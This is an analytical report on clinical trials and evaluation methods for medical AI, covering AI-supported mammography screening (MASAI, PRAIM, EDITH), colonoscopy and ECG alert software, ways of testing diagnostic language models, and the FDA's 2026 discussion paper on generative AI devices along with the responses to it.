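MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) ran in Sweden's national screening programme, at four sites in the south-west, from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for a mammogram, 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

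In the AI arm, a Dutch product called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. The software gave no score for another 0.7%. Those examinations had the usual double reading but were still counted in the AI arm, because software will sometimes fail in ordinary use too.

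Radiologists could see the score before they read the images, and the investigators meant it to influence them. Cancer is rare among women with low scores and more common among those with high scores, so a radiologist who knows the score should dismiss more harmless findings in the first group and look harder in the second. The software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists turned these marks on only at the end of each reading. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of these women.

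| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings, found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms. The 2003 laboratory test of early mammography aids implied about 88 false alarms for each extra cancer found.

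### The "12% reduction"

MASAI mainly tested whether removing most of the second readings would let more cancers through, so its primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The investigators set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the rate in the AI arm could be at most 1.2 times the rate in the other arm. That would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (January 2026), reported that the ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.2.

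The trial's ratio of 0.88 does not establish a reduction in interval cancers, though news reports presented it as one. AusDoc, for example, ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than under double reading. Interval cancers occurred in 82 women in the AI arm and 93 in the double-reading arm, and a gap of 11 can easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

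Interval cancers are so rare that proving a 12% reduction would take a much larger trial than MASAI, which had about 53,000 women in each arm. If the true rates were 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, including 38 larger than two centimetres, compared with 48 in the control arm. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only as description, and chance could explain differences of this size. The trial supports the conclusion that one radiologist using this software, with a second reading the mammograms it scores highest, misses at most slightly more cancers than two radiologists do, with a little over half the reading.

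### Where the extra cancers came from

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers was not. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI arm and 262 out of 355 in the other. The arms were almost the same size and women were assigned to them at random, so both should have had about the same number of women with cancer, but the AI arm recorded 65 more.

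Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm than in the control arm, but the control arm had only 11 more interval cancers afterwards. Chance may account for some of the remaining 65. Others probably have undetected counterparts in the control arm that will be found at a later screen, in which case the software led to earlier diagnosis. The rest may be overdiagnoses. All 65 are counted as successes in the sensitivity figure.

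The evidence from the types of cancer found is mixed. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, nearly all of them ductal carcinoma in situ. None of the extra ductal carcinomas in situ were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 were high-grade. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. But the AI arm also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other arm.

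In a July 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That inference is weak, because overdiagnosed cancers are also small and confined to the breast. Later screening rounds would be better evidence. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI arm in the next round, including fewer advanced ones.

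*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. MASAI also tested only one version of one product, on images from one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists who read the images had more than five years' screening experience. The radiologists recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Specificity was below 92% in the American facilities that Lehman and colleagues studied, and a programme in which one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to eliminate. The investigators did not record ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the software worked equally well across ethnic groups.

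### PRAIM, a study without random assignment

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI and covered more varied clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five makers. The software came from Vara, whose staff were among the researchers. It labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" and had a "safety net" feature that prompts a second look.

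Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the software for each examination. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it. The choices weren't random. The software had labelled 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so radiologists used it more on easy cases. The pairs of radiologists also differed in how often they used it.

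Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on the pair of radiologists and on the software's prediction, which they had for every woman. The correction changed the results greatly.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
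| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighted cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group had clearly more recalls in the raw figures but slightly fewer after weighting. The claim that the software found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the weighting, which can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. They tested the weighting with a placebo analysis, in which the apparent effect should disappear, and found a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%), so a remaining bias half as large as the main result is still possible.

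The safety net alerts provide evidence that does not depend on comparing the groups. An alert appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. The alerts added fewer than 204 detections, because the second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway, and a radiologist who expects an alert may read less carefully the first time.

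PRAIM adds to the concern about overdiagnosis. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose by 67.6%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Screening with the software found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, a much larger share than in MASAI. The 2025 results also leave out interval cancers, so they don't show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

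This gap matters most when estimating what would happen if no radiologist read the examinations labelled normal, as Vara's new European certificate allows. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than with double reading, and recalls 15% lower. They counted as missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among nearly 155,000 examinations labelled normal, but they couldn't count cancers in those examinations that nobody found.

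Paired studies put the same women's mammograms through both the old and the new procedure, which avoids PRAIM's problem of unlike groups. Hernström and colleagues cite two, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus software detected only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. The Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested the software as a third reader, with the radiologists unaware of its results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, triple reading did better than the usual two readers. The gain therefore seems to depend heavily on the product and how the clinic uses it, so a programme with a different arrangement from MASAI's can't assume it will get the same 29% increase.

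### A trial that added MRI scans

The newest randomised result appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used software to identify women who might have a hidden cancer even though two radiologists had judged their mammograms normal. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the software rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal mammograms as high-risk. Of these 4,555, 1,315 entered the trial and were randomly assigned to be offered an MRI scan or not.

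The investigators counted a late diagnosis if, within 27 months, a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes. They had already published this definition in 2024, in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, so they did not choose it to suit the results. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate of 4.8 per 1,000 among women offered MRI and 26.1 among the others. In this trial, that is about three women against 17, so the effect is large but the true ratio is uncertain.

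ScreenTrustMRI shows that MRI helps women whom this software selects. It doesn't directly show that the software selects better than, say, breast density, because MRI detects more cancers than mammography in any group of women and the trial had no arm in which doctors chose women for MRI by another method. The investigators compare their result with an earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, which offered MRI to women with very dense breasts. Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000 in ScreenTrustMRI and by 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The software seems to identify risk, because the rate of late diagnosis among women it rated low-risk was just under 3 per 1,000. Small cancers that MRI found early don't count against it in this outcome, so the trial doesn't measure overdiagnosis. It doesn't measure deaths either. No regulator has approved the software for clinical use.

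### What screening authorities have decided

Some screening programmes already use AI in reading mammograms, according to Hernström and colleagues. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel supports this use, although it calls the drop in interval cancers nonsignificant. Britain has decided to run its own trial first, called EDITH, which the UK government announced in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that recruitment had begun. The trial will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

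The design fills several of MASAI's gaps. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public register, about 30 centres will take part, and each will use one of several approved products, picked at random. Chance also decides how a centre reads the mammograms from a given clinic day:

- Two people read them, as now.
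- One person reads them, and the software takes the place of the second reader.
- The software sorts them first, and one or two people read each one depending on its score.

At least one person still reads every image, and at least two take part in the final decision. The investigators will analyse results by age, ethnicity and income group.

EDITH's two primary outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The investigators consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain, and they will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. A system that only just met both criteria would find cancer in half of the extra women it recalled. That is one false alarm per extra cancer, far fewer than the 49 per case that a 2% threshold allows. The main analysis will come before the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is known. British women have a mammogram every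 three years, so the evidence on missed cancers will arrive years after the first results, and ministers will have to decide whether to wait for it.

### More polyps, and a dispute over benefit

Randomised trials of AI began earlier in colonoscopy than in mammography. They have mostly measured the adenoma detection rate, which is how often doctors find at least one adenoma. The same rate fell in the Polish study of lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials of the polyp-marking software. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it. In a trial of 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, it was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it.

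Supporters take this as good evidence of benefit, because US research by Corley and colleagues in 2014 found that patients of doctors with higher detection rates were less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor with a high rate may simply be more thorough, and so also better at finding large or flat growths. In the Repici trial, the extra growths found with the software were mainly small. The software raised the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5% to 33.7%, and of 6 to 9 millimetres from 5.8% to 10.6%. Few growths this small ever become cancer, but patients still have each one removed, and are often scheduled for more frequent colonoscopies. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths.

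In 2025 an international panel writing in the *BMJ* recommended against routine use of the software. The recommendation was weak, meaning the panel expected informed patients to make different choices. The panel judged the effect on cancer to be small and uncertain, and weighed it against the burden of extra follow-up. The American Gastroenterological Association reviewed much the same trials that year and made no recommendation either way. The two groups disagree about how much a small adenoma matters, which another trial of detection rates would not settle.

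### An alert that reduced deaths

Lin and colleagues measured deaths in a trial in Taiwan, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Their software estimated a hospital patient's risk of dying from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted the doctor if the risk was high. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

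The upper end of the interval is close to 1, so the true effect could be very small. The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk recordings, as expected if the alert was responsible, and these patients also received more intensive care in the group with alerts. The warning named no disease, so the trial provides little evidence about which of the doctors' responses helped, or whether doctors in a less well-staffed hospital could respond in the same way.

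### Three devices in 1,357

Trials in real clinics are rare. Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, using the agency's list, a radiology catalogue, the trial register ClinicalTrials.gov and the research database PubMed. Of these devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three (0.2%) had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. Lunde concludes that authorisation has outpaced clinical testing, and that a device should count as ready only when it has shown lasting benefit to patients.

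The count is probably somewhat too low, because some trials, such as EDITH, are in a different register, and a search can miss a trial whose record doesn't name the product. New versions of one product, such as IDx-DR, can also appear as separate devices. Even if ten times as many devices had outcome studies, the share would be about 2%.

The more serious objection, set out by Lord, Irwig and Simes in 2006, is that many devices don't need such a trial. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease helps, and a new test finds the same cases as the old one with less harm or cost, evidence of its accuracy is enough, because patients will get the same treatment with the same effect. A new trial is necessary when the test finds additional cases that may respond differently to treatment than the patients in the earlier trials.

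Stroke software fits the first description well. It looks for a blocked artery on a brain scan and messages the specialist team, and other trials have already shown that removing the clot sooner leaves patients less disabled. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which four stroke centres switched the software on one after another, in random order, and patients reached the procedure about 11 minutes sooner. A further trial large enough to detect the effect of 11 minutes on disability would be wasteful. The autonomous eye exam comes close, since treatment for sight-threatening retinopathy is well established and the software looks for the same disease as an eye doctor, but the benefit depends on patients with a positive result getting to a clinic.

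Diagnostic software found extra cancers in MASAI and PRAIM and extra polyps in colonoscopy. Because it also finds a different mix of disease, the older treatment trials don't show how much the additional patients gain from treatment. Antibiotics work against sepsis, but the accuracy figures for sepsis alerts can't show whether an alert makes doctors give them sooner.

The argument also assumes that a device is as accurate in the clinic as in the study, which was not true of the early American mammography aids. Lunde's figure of three devices overstates the problem, because it counts against both stroke alerts and screening aids. It is harder to justify that only 34 devices had a registered prospective trial. Even where the treatment is known to work, someone has to check how accurate doctors are when they use the software in ordinary practice, and for most of these devices Lunde found no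 registered trial that would do so.

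## Testing language models that suggest diagnoses

A language model accepts any description of a patient and replies in sentences, often with several possible diagnoses, advice on tests and a judgement of urgency, whereas a mammogram classifier answers one fixed question about one kind of image. Researchers have had to find other ways to score language models' answers, and most of their evidence comes from written cases rather than patients.

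### Why the usual measures do not fit

Sensitivity and specificity require a yes-or-no result for a single disease. A language model could name any of thousands of diseases, most of them too rare for a study to include enough patients with each. Unlike a classifier, the model also has no threshold to raise or lower, but the wording of the request has some of the same effect. Asking for "the most likely diagnosis" gets one answer, and asking for "everything to consider" may get ten.

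The same question can also get different answers, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random. The company that sells the diagnostic product has often built it on another company's model. If the other company updates that model, the published accuracy no longer describes the current product. The FDA lists much the same difficulties, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and adds that changes to the instructions, the documents the software consults or its safety filters can alter its behaviour.

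### Whether the right diagnosis is on the list

The most common substitute is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) tested GPT-4 on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its first suggestion was right in 39% of the cases, and its list included the right diagnosis in 64%.

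If a model is scored on whether its list of suggestions includes the right diagnosis, lengthening the list can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose model A gives three suggestions per patient and includes the right one for 60 of 100 patients, while model B gives ten and includes it for 70. B scores higher, but it makes 930 wrong suggestions to A's 240. Each extra correct diagnosis comes with 69 more wrong ones, some of which will lead to tests. Studies should therefore fix the length of the list in advance.

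Top-k accuracy also weights every disease equally. Leaving a torn aorta off the list for a patient with chest pain lowers a model's score as much as leaving off a strained muscle. Counting missed dangerous diagnoses separately would show the difference, and so would counting the healthy or mildly ill patients whom the model sends to hospital.

### Who decides that an answer is right

Someone has to judge whether an answer such as "autoimmune inflammation of the brain" matches a final diagnosis of one particular type of encephalitis. Researchers usually have doctors grade the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. GPT-4's score on the 70 journal cases rises from 64% to 73% if graders accept a very close diagnosis as well as an exact one.

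Doctors' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model to grade the answers. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) has 5,000 health conversations and nearly 49,000 grading criteria written by doctors, and a model checks each answer against those criteria. Its developers found that the model agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other.

Average agreement can hide a bias towards one product. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The measured score is 69.5%, close to the true 70%. If the grader comes from the same family of models and tends to make the same mistakes, it might accept 30% of the wrong answers, and the score would be 75.5%. Doctors need to grade a random sample of each product's answers to detect this.

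### Asking the same question many times

Running each case once gives an unstable result, so careful studies repeat each question. Repetition can also distinguish between two models that are both right 70% of the time, where one is always right on 70 of 100 cases and always wrong on the other 30, while the other has a 70% chance of being right on every case. Taking the majority of 11 independent answers per case would raise the second model's accuracy to about 92% but leave the first model's unchanged.

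Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled several answers to each question from a model, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. A wide spread predicted errors, so it can serve as a warning. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as one learned from outdated training data.

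Asking a model about the same cases repeatedly does not increase the number of patients in a study. If a study asks a model about each of 100 cases ten times, it has 1,000 answers, but its confidence interval still has to reflect 100 cases.

### A model that is "90% sure"

A language model's stated confidence needs the same calibration check as a classifier's probabilities. If a model gives 90% confidence in its leading diagnosis for each of 100 patients and is right for 70, it has made 30 errors where the doctor expected ten.

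When a model states 90% confidence but is right for only 70 of 100 patients, the gap can change what the doctor should do. Suppose a confirmatory test would catch every error, and an uncaught error does as much harm as six needless tests. If the model were right for 90 patients, testing no one would leave ten errors, which would do as much harm as 60 needless tests. Testing everyone would mean 90 needless tests, so it would be better not to test. With 30 errors, testing no one does as much harm as 180 needless tests, while testing everyone means 70. A doctor who believes the stated 90% would therefore wrongly skip the test.

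A test on a few patients can expose an error this large. If the model were right 90% of the time, it would get 14 or fewer of 20 diagnoses right in only about one in 90 such tests. A developer could then display 70% wherever the model gives 90%, but as with any recalibration, the doctor still couldn't tell which 30 of every 100 diagnoses are wrong.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and found that even the better ones were only slightly more confident when right than when wrong. Newer models may do better, but each product needs its own check on the kinds of patients it will see.

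### Published case records

Results on written cases have improved quickly. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found an average accuracy of 52%, about the same as non-specialist doctors and below specialists. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, extended in 2025), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the 70 journal cases that GPT-4 had attempted. o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 89% of them, compared with 73% for GPT-4.

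One demanding test makes the model request the information it needs. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned 304 journal cases into exercises that begin with a short summary. The model or doctor then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model with the full record provides only what they request. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 80% of the cases, or 85.5% with no limit on the cost of tests. The 21 doctors averaged 20%, but they were generalists working on cases from every specialty, and they were barred from searching the internet, whereas doctors in practice can look things up and refer patients to specialists.

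Journal cases also don't represent ordinary patients well. Editors choose them because they are unusual, and every case has a known diagnosis. A model that favours rare diseases will score well on them but could do badly in a general practice, where most coughs are caused by colds. The cases may also have been in a model's training data, though Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between cases published before and after their model's training cutoff.

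The researchers also tested the model on real records from 76 patients in a Boston emergency department. From the triage notes alone, the model gave an exact or very close diagnosis for 51 patients (67%), while two senior doctors working from the same text did so for 42 and 38 patients. This is better evidence than the journal cases because nobody had edited the records for publication. But the doctors could not see the patients, and a nurse had already decided what to ask and write down.

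### Doctors with and without a model

Several trials have tested whether a model improves doctors' diagnoses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with GPT-4 plus their usual reference sources, or with the usual sources alone. Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

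The doctors had no training in using the model, and could ignore it or use it as a search engine. Later trials changed how doctors used such models. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 doctors listed possible diagnoses for journal cases, first unaided and then with help. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 44% of cases when they had search tools and 52% when they also had a Google model. The model's own lists included it in 59% of cases.

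*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 70 doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. Accuracy was 85% when they saw the model's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary reference sources. Both orders helped, but the difference between them may be due to chance, so the trial doesn't settle whether giving their own opinion first protects doctors against bad advice.

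Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors, as wrong marks on images do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a model, with errors planted in half the cases for one group. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other group, although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

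All four trials used written cases, and the models they tested are now out of date. A better model would give fewer wrong suggestions, but doctors would get less practice at catching them.

### When the history has to come from a patient

Patients rarely describe their symptoms as a written case would, because a written case is the product of a skilled interview. The interviewer has asked about the recent flight, noticed the swollen calf, recorded both, and left out irrelevant details such as a sore thumb.

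Suppose a model names the right diagnosis 90% of the time when it has the decisive finding and 40% of the time when it doesn't. It scores 90% on written cases, which always include the finding. If it elicits the finding in conversation with 60% of real patients, its accuracy with them is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%. Tests on written cases can't measure how often the model elicits the finding.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger drop. They gave 1,298 people in Britain a medical scenario and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models and the rest used whatever source they liked. Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no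 better than the comparison group. Transcripts showed users leaving out important details and sometimes passing over a correct suggestion.

The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have been less thorough than people with real symptoms. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues found that neither examination scores nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with human participants. That weakens the evidence from any test in which software plays the patient, including Microsoft's.

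A model built to take a history can do well with cooperative people. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), by Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, compared a model called AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Trained actors playing patients held typed consultations with AMIE or a doctor, without knowing which. Across 159 scenarios AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. However, the doctors had to use text chat, which few of them normally use to take a history, and actors know which details their character should mention.

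### Studies in working clinics

Google then tried AMIE on patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), 100 adults in Boston chatted with it before an appointment. A doctor watched each conversation, ready to stop it, but never had to. When researchers checked the medical records eight weeks later, the final diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 90% of patients and among its first three suggestions for 75%. The study had no comparison group, and patients willing to type to a chatbot days before a visit are probably not the sickest.

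The largest clinic study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which partnered with OpenAI on the study. The software read the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible serious error. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software.

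The reviewers worked from the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the research. Even so, the design accounts for language models' failures in conversation, because a trained clinician takes the history and the software checks the result.

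### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might judge such products. The paper changes no rules and describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. It leaves open whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions to the public in the FDA paper.

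The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices places each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples.

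| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust insulin |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Cautious wording doesn't lower the risk, and neither does adding "talk to your doctor". Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026) explains that advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "recommend". The FDA would judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, since a chat that starts with general information can end with instructions to the patient. The agency is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot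 a wrong answer.

The FDA bases its approach to testing before sale on how physicians train and qualify. Medical examiners can't test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then supervise practice. The software would first be tested on a set of benchmarks, chosen from ten kinds according to its use and risk. These include most of the substitutes described above: whether the software's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it answers consistently over repeated runs and reworded questions, whether it asks the right follow-up questions, and whether it recognises an emergency. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure. Makers would have to test the finished product, not just the base model, and any model used as a grader would have to be independent of both the maker and the base model's developer.

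Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms:

- running the software on past patients' real information
- running it live with its output hidden from staff
- consultations with trained actors
- having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes randomised

The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary, but the evidence from Britain suggests it should insist on one for models that question the public. Records of past patients contain a history that someone else has already taken, so testing a model on them can't show how well it takes a history itself, and testing it with actors may not either.

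Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is a low standard for software that would replace a specialist, but perhaps a fair one where patients would otherwise see nobody. Lenz points out that the paper doesn't explain how makers should work out pass marks for products whose answers vary, and thinks that question should come first.

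### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The most contested idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after it goes on sale. The maker would periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for falling performance. Repeating the benchmarks would also help when another company changes the base model, since a study done before sale can't anticipate that change.

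Monitoring takes time to reveal a problem, and patients are at risk in the meantime. Suppose a maker believes its product gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations, but the true rate is 4%. By the sample-size formula for sensitivity, reviewers need to check about 480 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they check 100 of the product's 10,000 conversations each month, this takes about five months, and about 1,000 more people than expected receive dangerous advice in that time. Checking more conversations each month would shorten the delay, so relying on monitoring is reasonable only if the FDA decides before sale how many must be checked and can stop sales quickly.

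Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data for this purpose.

The FDA also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which a base model's developer would describe the model's training data, its known failures in health care and plans for notifying customers of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The agency concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

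### The responses

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Business groups mostly accepted the two scales but objected to how the FDA might use them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers could place the same product differently. It fears that a small change in a product's description could greatly increase the requirements, and that firms would design products to avoid the stricter ones. It opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It also rejects general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks that show where a product is and isn't reliable.

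The Chamber is right about competency. A doctor who passes an examination has also spent years with patients, so examiners can assume abilities that a language model with the same marks may lack, as the British trial showed. The Chamber's argument about patients is weaker, because it proposes judging the safeguards between a model's output and a clinical decision, and there may be none when a patient decides alone not to go to hospital.

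Innolitics, which prepares device applications for its clients, supports trading premarket evidence for monitoring after sale. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version at one time and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Its clients would save money under this trade, but its point about versions is sound.

Provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for the safety and performance of AI tools, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, also urged clear accountability (Struck 2026, *ATA Action Urges FDA Risk Based Oversight and Clear Accountability*). The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, wants oversight that increases with risk.

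In MedTech Dive's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that patients responding to an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, which closed in December 2025, called for stronger reporting after sale. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do that reporting, and device companies opposed a universal monitoring requirement. The companies' position is hard to reconcile with the proposal to accept monitoring in place of evidence, because a maker can't fairly offer that substitute and also keep monitoring optional.

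Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance years later.

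## United States: when the software is a medical device, and what evidence is required

The FDA can demand evidence only for software that is legally a medical device. American law defines a device by its intended use, so a program sold for diagnosing disease would normally qualify. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from this definition. A maker whose software meets the Act's four criteria can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence of accuracy.

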